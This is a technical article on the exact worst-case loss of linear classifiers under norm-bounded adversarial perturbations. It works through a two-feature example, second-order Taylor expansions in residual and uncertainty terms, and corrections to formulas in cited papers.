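# Worst-case loss of linear classifiers under l2 adversarial perturbation: exact formulas, Taylor bounds and robustness certificates

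## The classifier, the adversary and the loss

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of their features. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine are familiar examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier do badly. The worst-case loss, also called the adversarial loss, is the largest penalty that any change up to a given size can cause. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute this loss for most models, but for a linear classifier it has an exact formula and a simple approximation from a Taylor expansion.

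Linear classifiers can be fragile. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most increased the loss, the error rate rose to 99%. They explain that many small pixel changes that line up with the weights add up to a large change in the weighted sum. Linear models also matter in their own right. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, point to genetics and computational biology, where features often far outnumber observations and heavily regularised simple models are the usual choice.

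### Score, margin and distance

The input is a vector x of d numbers. The classifier computes the score s = w·x + b, where w is a weight vector and b is an intercept. It predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. The points with score zero form the decision boundary, which is perpendicular to w. This boundary is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

Logistic regression also converts the score s into a probability for class +1, using the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This probability equals 1/2 on the boundary, and the sigmoid has the symmetry σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s).

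Let y be the true label, +1 or −1. The margin m = ys is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. By the symmetry just mentioned, σ(m) is the probability the model gives to the true class.

All the calculations use one small example, with w = (3, 4), b = 0, x = (0.4, 0.2) and y = +1. The score is 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 2, so the margin is also 2, and the model gives the correct class a probability of σ(2) = 0.8808.

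The margin has a defect as a measure of safety. As Ma, Charikar and colleagues (2021) point out in their notes for Stanford's machine learning course, doubling both w and b doubles every margin without changing a single prediction. What stays put under such rescaling is the distance to the boundary. To find it for a point on the positive side, walk from x straight towards the boundary, along −w/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean (or l2) norm of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. After a distance D the score must be zero:

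w·(x − D w/‖w‖₂) + b = 0, which gives D = s/‖w‖₂.

With the label included, the general expression for the distance is m/‖w‖₂. No shorter step reaches the boundary, because this one is the perpendicular projection of x onto it. *Min-Distance Attacks* (Chan, 2020) derives the same step as the smallest l2 attack on a two-class linear model. In the example, ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance is 2/5 = 0.4 and the step ends at (0.16, −0.12). Replacing w by (6, 8) doubles the margin to 4 but leaves the distance at 0.4.

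The word "margin" has different meanings in different papers. Ma and colleagues call m the functional margin and m/‖w‖₂ the geometric margin, while *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) uses "margin" alone only for the smallest value of m/‖w‖₂ over a whole data set. A formula copied from one paper to another may therefore be missing a factor of ‖w‖₂.

### Four losses and two ways to write a label

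A loss function turns the margin into a penalty. The table gives the values of four common loss functions for the worked point, along with their values if its true label had been −1.

| Loss | Formula | Label +1 (m = 2) | Label −1 (m = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if m ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | 3 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 1 | 9 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.1269 | 2.1269 |

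The 0-1 loss counts mistakes, including, by the cautious convention, any point exactly on the boundary. It is usually the loss people care about, but it is flat almost everywhere, so gradient methods get no direction from it and training uses one of the other losses instead. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, which drops to zero once the margin reaches 1. The logistic loss never reaches zero, and a larger margin always lowers it, as Ren (2024) remarks in *Controling Complexity*.

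The squared loss falls until m = 1 and then rises, so the worked point has a loss of 1 because its margin is above 1. Results on worst-case loss often assume a loss that never increases with the margin. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) makes this assumption throughout. The logistic, hinge and 0-1 losses satisfy it, but the squared loss does not.

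Many papers write labels as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, using t = (y + 1)/2. With t in {0, 1} and p = σ(s), logistic regression minimises the binary cross-entropy, −t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p). If t = 1, the loss is −ln σ(s). If t = 0, it is −ln(1 − σ(s)), which equals −ln σ(−s). Since m = ys, both cases equal −ln σ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)), the logistic loss in the table. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) writes the same loss as ln(1 + e^s) − ts. With t = 1, subtracting s turns ln(1 + e^s) into ln(1 + e^(−s)).

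The squared loss, by contrast, depends on whether the negative class is labelled 0 or −1. If a negative example has a score of 2, the loss is 4 with the label 0 and 9 with the label −1.

### Residual and uncertainty

Two quantities built from the model's probability control how the logistic loss responds to an attack. The residual q = 1 − σ(m) is the probability the model gives to the wrong class. In 0/1 notation, it is |σ(s) − t|, the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the label. The uncertainty v = q(1 − q) is the variance of a label drawn with the model's probabilities, and it peaks at 1/4 when the model gives both classes equal probability.

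For the worked point,

- q = 1 − 0.8808 = 0.1192
- v = 0.1192 × 0.8808 = 0.1050
- clean loss = −ln(0.8808) = 0.1269

where "clean" means before any perturbation. Flip the true label to −1 and the residual jumps to 0.8808, while the uncertainty stays at 0.1050. A confident mistake and an equally confident correct answer have the same v, so v alone gives no information about whether the model is right.

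The residual and the clean loss depend on the margin, not on the distance to the boundary, so they change when the weights are rescaled. Doubling the weights to (6, 8) reduces the residual to 0.0180 and the clean loss to 0.0181, about a seventh of its previous value, although the classifier makes the same decisions and the boundary is just as close. A low clean loss is therefore poor evidence of robustness unless one also looks at ‖w‖₂.

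### The adversary and its budget

The adversary knows w, b, x and y, and may replace x by x + δ for any δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. The number ε is the attack budget, in the same units as the input. The allowed inputs fill a ball of radius ε around x (a disc, in the two-dimensional example). For a loss ℓ, the worst-case loss is

max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of ℓ( y(w·(x + δ) + b) ).

The adversary changes the input, but the loss is still computed with the original label y. This is appropriate only if the true class is the same throughout the ball, so choosing ε involves an assumption about the data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, states that researchers should choose ε small enough that the perturbed examples keep their class.

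Chan distinguishes two kinds of attack. A minimum-distance attack uses the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction. When a linear classifier's prediction is correct, the length of that perturbation is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. A maximum-loss attack uses the perturbation of a fixed length that makes the loss as large as possible, and the resulting loss is the worst-case loss.

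The perturbation affects the score only through w·δ, so the maximum over a d-dimensional ball reduces to a maximum over an interval. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, and Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, notes that w·δ takes exactly the values from −ε‖w‖₂ to ε‖w‖₂ as δ ranges over the ball. The interval's half-length, r = ε‖w‖₂, is the score budget, the most by which the adversary can lower the margin. For the logistic loss, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss at margin m − r. For the worked point, an attack budget of 0.1 gives r = 0.5, and a budget of 0.4 gives r = 2, which equals the whole margin and moves the point to the boundary.

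Comparing m with the score budget r corrects for the scale of the weights. Doubling the weights doubles both m and r, so the attack budget at which r equals m does not change.

### The Euclidean ball is a choice

An adversary's perturbations can be limited by measures other than Euclidean length. The main alternative is the max norm, which caps the change to each coordinate separately, so the allowed inputs fill a box. Goodfellow and colleagues motivated it by sensor precision. An 8-bit image does not record differences below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier's output should not change when every pixel changes by less than that.

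Under a max-norm budget, the worst perturbation shifts each coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the margin. The margin then drops by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This gives the logistic loss in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), ln(1 + exp(−y x·w + c‖w‖₁)), where c is the budget and there is no intercept. In the worked example ‖w‖₁ = 7, so a max-norm budget of 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.7, while an l2 budget of 0.1 lowers it by 0.5. The comparison slightly favours the max-norm adversary, because the box with half-width 0.1 contains the disc of radius 0.1 and its corners lie 0.141 from the centre.

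In high dimensions, ‖w‖₁ can be much larger than ‖w‖₂. If all d weights have the same size a, then ‖w‖₁ = da and ‖w‖₂ = √d·a. A max-norm box of half-width ε fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius ε√d, so people convert a max-norm budget to an l2 budget by multiplying by √d. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) uses a max-norm budget of 3/255 on colour images of 224 × 224 pixels and pairs it with an l2 budget of 5; the exact product is about 4.6. The same number can therefore be a trivial budget in one norm and too large to defend against in another. The norm also affects the weights that adversarial training produces. Ribeiro and colleagues note that training against l2 attacks behaves much like ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights, and training against max-norm attacks behaves like the Lasso, which sets many of them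 to zero.

There is little evidence that any particular norm is the right one. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that researchers mostly default to the l1, l2 or max norm without considering others, and often set the size of the budget arbitrarily. In their image experiments, norms with exponents of about 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best trade-off between sparse and smooth perturbations. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) had six US election security experts look at physical examples and vote on which perturbation levels were imperceptible. They chose 16/255 for the max norm and 2 for l2. This gives the budget some basis, but the values come from one kind of image and one panel.

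A more basic objection is that real attackers may not care about small norms. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) found a lack of concrete security scenarios that require the small-perturbation rule, and *Defense Against the Dark Arts* describes norm balls as a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and hard. This objection seems right. An l2 worst-case loss is exact for a given ball, but it doesn't establish that the ball resembles anything an attacker would do, or that the features have comparable units. Switching one feature from metres to millimetres changes which inputs the ball covers.

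### Why bound a loss that has an exact formula?

The worst-case logistic loss of a two-class linear model takes one line to compute, so anyone who only wants its value has no reason to approximate it.

The second-order expansion, clean loss + qr + vr²/2, shows more clearly than the exact formula where the worst-case loss comes from. The term qr grows with how wrong the model is, and vr²/2 grows with how uncertain it is. These terms can contribute quite different amounts at two points with the same worst-case loss.

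The expansion also lets us compare different training methods. Mixup, a form of data augmentation, trains on weighted averages of pairs of examples and of their labels. It involves no adversary, and its loss looks nothing like a maximum over a ball. Zhang and colleagues expanded the mixup and adversarial losses to second order, found the residual and the uncertainty in each, and compared them term by term. *GenLabel* (2022) did the same for a variant of mixup that relabels the averaged examples. These comparisons are between expansions, which is weaker than comparing the losses themselves.

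With more than two classes, an exact formula is not always available. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives a closed form for the worst-case multi-class hinge loss, but gives only an upper bound for softmax cross-entropy, the usual multi-class version of the logistic loss. For general models, Awasthi and colleagues recall that even checking whether a given model is robust at a single input is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. Work on these models therefore relies on bounds and expansions, and Zhang and colleagues extend theirs to neural networks with ReLU units, which are piecewise linear.

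In the two-class linear model, we can compare such a bound with the true value. This check is useful because a Taylor polynomial without its remainder is an approximation and can fall below the loss it approximates.

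## Computing the exact worst-case loss

For a two-class linear model and an l2 attack budget, three steps give the true worst-case loss.

1. Compute the margin m = y(w·x + b) and the score budget r = ε‖w‖₂.
2. Subtract, to get the lowest margin the adversary can reach, m − r.
3. Evaluate the loss function at m − r.

This works for any loss that never increases as the margin grows, so it covers the logistic, hinge and 0-1 losses. The squared loss needs a different last step.

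### Why the answer is exact

A perturbation δ changes the margin from m to m + y w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality w·δ stays between −r and r, so the margin cannot fall below m − r. One perturbation gets exactly that far:

δ* = −yεw/‖w‖₂.

The perturbation δ* has length ε, and y w·δ* = −y²ε(w·w)/‖w‖₂ = −ε‖w‖₂, because y² = 1. Equality in Cauchy–Schwarz requires parallel vectors, so no other perturbation in the ball reaches m − r unless w = 0. In that case the score is constant and no perturbation changes it. Otherwise, δ* points directly toward the decision boundary when the prediction is correct and directly away from it when the prediction is wrong.

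The other half of the proof shows that if the loss never increases with the margin, the largest loss in the ball occurs at the smallest margin. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) use this step for max-norm attacks in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, replacing the maximum of the loss with the loss at the minimum margin. Awasthi and colleagues use the same equality for other norms. The loss need not be convex or smooth, so the equality holds even for the 0-1 loss, which is a step function.

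The adversary has a separate budget for each input, so the worst-case loss over a data set is the average of the worst-case losses on the individual examples. Since r depends only on w and ε, it is the same for every example, and the full calculation requires one more vector norm than the clean loss.

### The worked point at a budget of 0.2

With w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.2, the score budget is r = 0.2 × 5 = 1. The margin falls from 2 to 1, and the worst perturbation is

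δ* = −0.2 × (3, 4)/5 = (−0.12, −0.16).

Recomputing the score at the moved input confirms this. The moved input is (0.28, 0.04), and its score is 3 × 0.28 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.84 + 0.16 = 1. The logistic loss rises from 0.1269 to ln(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.3133, and the probability of the correct class drops from 0.8808 to 0.7311.

Other perturbations of the same length increase the loss less. Changing only the second feature, with δ = (0, −0.2), gives a score of 1.2 and a loss of 0.2633. Changing only the first, with δ = (−0.2, 0), gives a score of 1.4 and a loss of 0.2204. The perturbation δ = (−0.16, 0.12) is perpendicular to the weight vector, so the score stays at 2.

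This check is worth running in code because people often mistakenly divide by ‖w‖₂² instead of ‖w‖₂. In the example, the resulting vector has the right direction but a length of 0.04, so the score drops only to 1.8.

If the true label is −1, the same input has a margin of −2 and the adversary moves it by (0.12, 0.16). This raises the loss from 2.1269 to 3.0486, an increase of 0.9217, compared with 0.1863 when the input is correctly classified. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) prove general limits on this increase in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*. Averaged over the data, an attack raises the logistic loss of a linear classifier by at most ε‖w‖₂ and by at least ε‖w‖₂/2 times the error rate. These limits hold because the logistic loss never changes faster than the margin, and changes at least half as fast on the wrong side of the boundary. Both increases in the example are within these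 limits, since r = ε‖w‖₂ = 1.

### The formula for each loss

The worst-case losses are

- logistic: ln(1 + e^(r − m))
- hinge: max(0, 1 − m + r)
- 0-1: 1 if m ≤ r, otherwise 0
- squared: (|y − s| + r)²

Unlike the other losses, the squared loss penalises scores that are too high as well as too low. The error after the attack is y − s − w·δ, where w·δ can take any value from −r to r. The worst-case attack pushes the score further in the direction it already errs. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) gives this attack as a step of length ε along the weight vector, with the sign of s − y.

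In the worked example the score is 2 and the label is 1, so the score is already too high. The worst perturbation at ε = 0.2 is therefore (+0.12, +0.16), which moves the input away from the decision boundary. The score rises to 3 and the loss rises from 1 to 4. Mistakenly substituting m − r = 1 into the squared loss would give a worst-case loss of 0, which is less than the clean loss. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) notes that both directions are equally bad if the score equals the label exactly.

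More generally, *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that the maximum of any convex loss lies at one of the two ends of the interval, at a score of s − r or s + r. It's therefore enough to evaluate the loss at both ends and keep the larger value. A loss that is neither convex nor monotone can peak inside the interval, which then has to be searched, but the search is one-dimensional however many features there are.

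The table applies the four formulas to the worked point.

| Attack budget ε | Lowest margin m − r | Logistic | Hinge | 0-1 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.1269 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.2014 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.3133 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6931 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.6 | −1 | 1.3133 | 2 | 1 | 16 |

The logistic loss increases with any perturbation budget ε > 0. The hinge loss stays at zero until the lowest margin falls below 1, just past ε = 0.2. The 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 at ε = 0.4, which is the distance to the boundary.

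Software that searches for the worst-case input by following gradients can fail where the hinge loss is flat. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that a one-step gradient attack already solves the adversary's problem for linear models, so the multi-step attacks used in deep learning add nothing. This holds as long as the gradient is nonzero. At the worked point, the margin is 2 and the hinge loss has zero gradient, so a gradient attack would leave the input unchanged, even though the worst-case hinge loss at ε = 0.5 is 1.5. Computing the perturbation directly from w avoids this problem.

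### Other norms

The proof used the Euclidean norm in only one place, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any other norm, Hölder's inequality and its generalisations do the same job, and the score budget becomes

r = ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* = max of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the score. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The dual of the max norm is the l1 norm, which is why the logistic formula in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* contains ε‖w‖₁. Conversely, the dual of the l1 norm is the max norm, so if ε limits the sum of the absolute changes, the score can change by at most ε times the largest absolute weight.

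For the worked point and a budget of 0.2 in each norm:

| Norm of the budget | Worst perturbation | r | Lowest margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | (0, −0.2) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2633 |
| l2 | (−0.12, −0.16) | 1 | 1 | 0.3133 |
| max norm | (−0.2, −0.2) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.4375 |

The l1 adversary puts the whole perturbation on the feature with the largest absolute weight, the l2 adversary moves each feature in proportion to its weight, and the max-norm adversary moves every feature by the full amount. For any w, the worst-case loss never decreases from l1 to l2 to max-norm, because the l1 ball lies inside the l2 ball of the same radius, which lies inside the max-norm box.

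Maurya and colleagues give a single expression for the worst perturbation in any norm, −yεv/‖v‖, where v is a vector that attains the maximum in the definition of the dual norm. For norms other than l2, v may not be unique. If two weights tie for the largest magnitude, an l1 adversary can use either feature or split its budget between them, and a max-norm adversary can change a feature with zero weight by any amount up to ε. Every choice of v gives the same loss.

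The best-known one-step attack moves every feature by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. This is optimal for a max-norm budget but generally not for an l2 budget. Scaled to an l2 budget of 0.2, the sign step is (−0.141, −0.141) and lowers the margin by 0.99, compared with 1 for the optimal l2 step. The gap is small here only because the two weights are similar. If one of d nonzero weights is much larger than the rest, the sign step achieves only about 1/√d of the possible reduction.

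The max-norm formula is also relevant to a disagreement about why linear classifiers are fragile. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same explanation as Goodfellow and colleagues, that small changes add up across many dimensions. Tanay and Griffin (2018) disagree in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, arguing that adversarial examples exist when the boundary lies close to the data, whatever the number of dimensions.

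Suppose that all d weights equal a, and that each feature contributes on average μ towards the correct class. The attack lowers the margin by εda and the typical margin is μda, so d cancels and the attack succeeds on a typical input when ε is at least μ. Tanay and Griffin are therefore right that dimension alone does not determine whether a classifier is fragile. But when d is large, a classifier can be accurate even if μ is very small, because independent noise averages out over many features, and such a classifier will be fragile. The two explanations seem compatible to this extent.

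### Rescaling the weights

Writing D = m/‖w‖₂ for the distance to the boundary, the lowest margin is

m − r = ‖w‖₂(D − ε).

The attack reduces the distance to the decision boundary by ε, and the norm of w multiplies the result. Tanay and Griffin call this norm a scaling parameter on the loss. The next table shows the effect of rescaling w in the example, for one budget ε below the distance of 0.4 and one above it.

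| Weights | Distance | Clean logistic loss | Worst case, ε = 0.2 | Worst case, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2) | 0.4 | 0.3133 | 0.4741 | 0.8259 |
| (3, 4) | 0.4 | 0.1269 | 0.3133 | 0.9741 |
| (6, 8) | 0.4 | 0.0181 | 0.1269 | 1.3133 |
| (30, 40) | 0.4 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 5.0067 |

The same perturbation is the worst for all four classifiers. Larger weights reduce the worst-case loss when the point is further than ε from the boundary and increase it when the point is closer. Ranking classifiers by their worst-case logistic loss can therefore be misleading. At ε = 0.2, the classifier in the last row looks thousands of times safer than the one in the second, although both are equally easy to fool. It is better to also report the distance to the boundary or the worst-case 0-1 loss, since rescaling the weights changes neither.

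Tanay and Griffin work out the limits of the clean loss for very large and very small weights, and replacing D with D − ε gives the limits of the worst-case loss. With very large weights, the loss at each point is about ‖w‖₂ × max(0, ε − D), so only points that are already on the wrong side of the boundary, or that the adversary can push across it, contribute. With very small weights, the logistic loss is about ln 2 − ‖w‖₂(D − ε)/2, so every point contributes and the attack adds ε‖w‖₂/2 to the loss at each one.

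### Standardised features

Many people standardise their data before fitting a linear model, subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The fitted weights then apply to the standardised features, so multiplying their norm by an attack budget in raw units gives the wrong r.

Let feature j have standard deviation τⱼ, and let uⱼ be its weight in the standardised model. A raw change of δⱼ is a standardised change of δⱼ/τⱼ, so the weight in raw units is wⱼ = uⱼ/τⱼ, and

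r = ε √(Σ (uⱼ/τⱼ)²).

Suppose the two features in the example have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. The classifier with raw weights (3, 4) then has standardised weights (0.3, 2), whose norm is 2.02. Using that norm with ε = 0.2 gives r = 0.40 and a worst-case loss of 0.1847, while the true value is 0.3133. With standard deviations above 1, the computed loss is too high instead. The margin is correct in either set of units, so checking the clean loss does not reveal the error.

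Dividing the features by different numbers turns a ball into an ellipsoid. The theorem of Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues holds for any norm, including one whose unit ball is an ellipsoid, so the closed form still holds and only the norm changes. The budget can also be set in standardised units, for instance because the raw features mix ages, incomes and blood pressures. Then ‖u‖₂ is the right norm, and the ellipsoid is in raw space. Both choices are legitimate, but they describe different adversaries. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the norm and the radius as part of the robustness specification, which should also include the units.

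If every feature is divided by the same number, the l2 ball stays a ball, and it is enough to divide ε by that number. For example, when pixel values from 0 to 255 are rescaled to the range 0 to 1, ε is divided by 255.

### Inputs with a limited range

Pixel intensities, proportions and counts can't take every value, but the ball around an input may include invalid ones. If part of the ball lies outside the valid range, a real adversary has fewer perturbations to choose from than the formula allows, so the loss at m − r is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss.

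Suppose that both features in the example must lie between 0 and 1. The worst perturbation reduces the second feature by 0.8ε, from a starting value of 0.2, so the formula is exact up to ε = 0.25. At ε = 0.3 the unrestricted worst input is (0.22, −0.04), which is invalid. There are three numbers one might compute:

- The formula gives a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.4741.
- Clipping the invalid input to (0.22, 0) gives a score of 0.66 and a loss of 0.4166.
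- The worst *valid* input is (0.176, 0), with a score of 0.529 and a loss of 0.4632.

Clipping underestimates the worst-case loss because the clipped perturbation has a length of only 0.27, which is less than ε. The optimal perturbation moves the second feature to 0 and then moves the first as far as ε still allows. In general, one moves each feature by −yλwⱼ, stops it at the edge of its range, and increases λ until the whole perturbation has length ε or every feature with a non-zero weight has reached its edge. Bisection finds λ.

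Restricting inputs to the valid range can change whether an attack can succeed, as well as the size of the loss. Without the restriction, the point in the worked example is 0.4 from the boundary, but the shortest step to the boundary ends at (0.16, −0.12), which is outside the range. The only point in the range with a score of zero is the origin, which is 0.447 away. At ε = 0.42, the formula therefore gives a worst-case 0-1 loss of 1, although no valid input in the ball reaches the boundary.

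Any other restriction on the adversary has the same effect. For instance, Suggala and colleagues propose to count only perturbations that don't change the label given by a reference classifier, such as a human. The loss at m − r then overstates the worst-case loss over the remaining perturbations, unless δ* is one of them.

### The intercept

The intercept b changes the margin but not r, because the adversary can change x but not b. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* derives its hinge and logistic formulas for a score with an intercept, and the attack lowers the margin by only ε times the dual norm of w. With b = −1 and ε = 0.2, the worked point has a margin of 1 and r is still 1. The attack now just reaches the boundary, and the worst-case logistic loss is 0.6931.

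Some software stores the intercept as an extra weight on a constant feature equal to 1. Including that weight in the norm is a mistake, because it lets the adversary change the constant. For w = (3, 4) and b = 12, the norm becomes 13 instead of 5, so a budget of 0.2 gives r = 2.6 instead of the correct value of 1.

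## Expanding the loss into residual and uncertainty terms

The exact worst-case logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(r − m)). A second-order Taylor expansion splits its increase over the clean loss into a residual part and an uncertainty part. The expansion replaces the loss around the clean input with a quadratic that has the same value, slope and curvature there, and the adversary then maximises the quadratic.

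### The derivation

The algebra is shortest with 0/1 labels, where the loss is ln(1 + e^s) − ts.

1. **Slope.** Differentiating with respect to the score gives σ(s) − t. This is −q when t = 1 and q when t = 0, so it equals −yq in both cases. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so the gradient with respect to the input is −yqw, the signed residual times the weight vector.
2. **Curvature.** Differentiating again gives σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) = v, and the label drops out. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, is v wwᵀ, where wwᵀ is the matrix with entries wᵢwⱼ.
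3. **Quadratic.** Together these give ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) − yq(w·δ) + v(w·δ)²/2.
4. **Maximum.** Let a = −y w·δ be the margin the adversary removes, which can be anything from −r to r. The increase is qa + va²/2. Since q and v are positive, both parts are largest at a = r.

The result is

worst-case loss ≈ clean loss + qr + vr²/2.

The residual term is qr and the uncertainty term is vr²/2. For the worked point at ε = 0.2, where r = 1, the gradient is −0.1192 × (3, 4) = (−0.358, −0.477), and the Hessian is 0.1050 times the matrix with rows (9, 12) and (12, 16). The perturbation (−0.12, −0.16) gives a residual term of 0.1192 from the gradient and an uncertainty term of 0.0525 from the Hessian. The total is 0.1269 + 0.1192 + 0.0525 = 0.2986, which is 0.0146 below the exact value of 0.3133. At other margins, the expansion can overestimate the loss.

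The same perturbation δ* maximises both the quadratic and the true loss, so the only error comes from dropping the higher-order terms. This is a special feature of linear scores. The Hessian has rank one, so the loss curves only along w, and the problem reduces to choosing the value of a.

Quadratics from other models are harder to maximise. In *SOAR*, Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) build a training penalty for neural networks from a second-order expansion. Because maximising a general quadratic over a max-norm box is NP-hard, they enclose the box in an l2 ball of radius ε√d. A linear classifier doesn't need this step, because setting r = ε‖w‖₁ in the expansion handles the box directly. For the worked point at ε = 0.2, the enclosing ball gives an r only slightly larger, 1.414 instead of 1.4. But if only one of d weights is nonzero, it makes r too large by a factor of √d.

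### Lemma 3.2 and a missing square

The expansion is Lemma 3.2 of Zhang and colleagues, who use it to compare adversarial training with mixup. They write θ for the weights, g for the sigmoid and η for the radius of the ball, and their labels are 0 and 1:

loss + η |g(x·θ) − y| ‖θ‖₂ + (η²/2) g(x·θ)(1 − g(x·θ)) ‖θ‖₂².

The absolute value is q, the product g(1 − g) is v, and η‖θ‖₂ is r. Their adversary has radius η = ε√d, so their ε is not the attack budget. *SOAR* has the same formula, with the same factor of √d. The names "residual" and "uncertainty" for the formula's two components are from Ma, Faghri and colleagues.

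The last line of the proof in Zhang and colleagues' appendix has ‖θ‖₂ in the final term where the lemma has ‖θ‖₂². The lemma is right, since the Hessian contributes (w·δ)², which is quadratic in the weights. The proof's formula gives an uncertainty term of 0.0105 for the worked point instead of 0.0525. The mistake can also be found by checking units. Measuring the inputs in millimetres instead of metres multiplies ε by 1,000 and divides the weights by 1,000, so a correct formula can depend on ε and the weights only through the product ε‖w‖₂. The proof also uses an equals sign between the worst-case loss and its expansion, where it should use an approximation sign.

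Their version for neural networks has a similar slip. The uncertainty term in the general definition has an extra factor of d, which does not match the formula just above it.

### The exact increase

The increase in loss also has a short exact form. Subtracting the clean loss from the worst-case loss gives

ln(1 + e^(r − m)) − ln(1 + e^(−m)) = ln[ (1 + e^(−m)e^r) / (1 + e^(−m)) ].

Since 1 − q = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and q = e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)), the fraction splits into two pieces, and

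worst-case loss − clean loss = ln(1 − q + qe^r).

For the worked point at r = 1, this is ln(0.8808 + 0.1192 × 2.7183) = 0.1863, as before. In code, log1p(q × expm1(r)) is a good way to compute it, because subtracting one loss from the other is imprecise when the margin is large and the two are nearly equal.

The right-hand side is the cumulant generating function of a Bernoulli variable B that equals 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. This function is the logarithm of the average of e^(rB), which is (1 − q) + qe^r. Expanding it in powers of r gives the cumulants of B. The coefficient of r is the mean q, the coefficient of r²/2 is the variance v = q(1 − q), and the coefficient of r³/6 is v(1 − 2q), which measures skewness. The truncated expansion therefore keeps the mean and variance of B and drops the skewness and all higher cumulants.

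The variable B equals 1 if a label drawn at random using the model's probabilities differs from the true label.

The identity is old, and Collins, Schapire and Singer use it with the opposite sign in *Logistic Regression, AdaBoost and Bregman Distances* to compute how far the logistic loss falls when a training step raises the margin. It is also a special case of a general fact about exponential families of distributions, such as the Bernoulli and the normal. Each family has a log-partition function, which makes its probabilities add up to one, and the difference between two values of this function is a cumulant generating function, as Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026) recall in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression*. For logistic regression, the log-partition function is ln(1 + e^s), which equals the loss when t = 0.

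At the worked point with r = 1, adding the third cumulant raises the approximation from 0.2986 to 0.3120, close to the exact 0.3133. But the full series converges only when r is below √(m² + π²), because ln(1 + e^(r − m)) is singular at the complex numbers r = m ± iπ. For the worked point, the limit is r = 3.72, or an attack budget of 0.74. Beyond that limit, adding terms eventually makes the approximation worse.

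*On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) raises this kind of objection to the quadratic approximation for dropout, a training method that sets random features to zero. It argues that the underlying Taylor expansion diverges and that work built on the approximation is ill-founded. That conclusion seems too strong, because Taylor's theorem gives a quadratic an exact remainder at any r, whether or not the infinite series converges. The approximation's accuracy therefore depends on the size of the remainder. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, compared the dropout approximation with the true penalty and found it generally very accurate, though somewhat too high for predicted probabilities near 1/2 and too low for very confident predictions.

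### What the residual and the uncertainty measure

As the adversary lowers the margin from m to m − a, the probability of the wrong class rises to σ(a − m), and the loss grows with a at a rate equal to this probability. The rate starts at the residual q and rises as the margin falls, initially at speed v. The residual term is the increase in loss calculated as if the rate stayed at q. The uncertainty term corrects for the rise in the rate as if its speed stayed at v.

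The full attack lowers the margin by r, which multiplies the odds of the wrong class by e^r, and the new residual follows from these odds. At the worked point with r = 1, the odds rise from 0.135 to 0.368 and the residual from 0.119 to 0.269.

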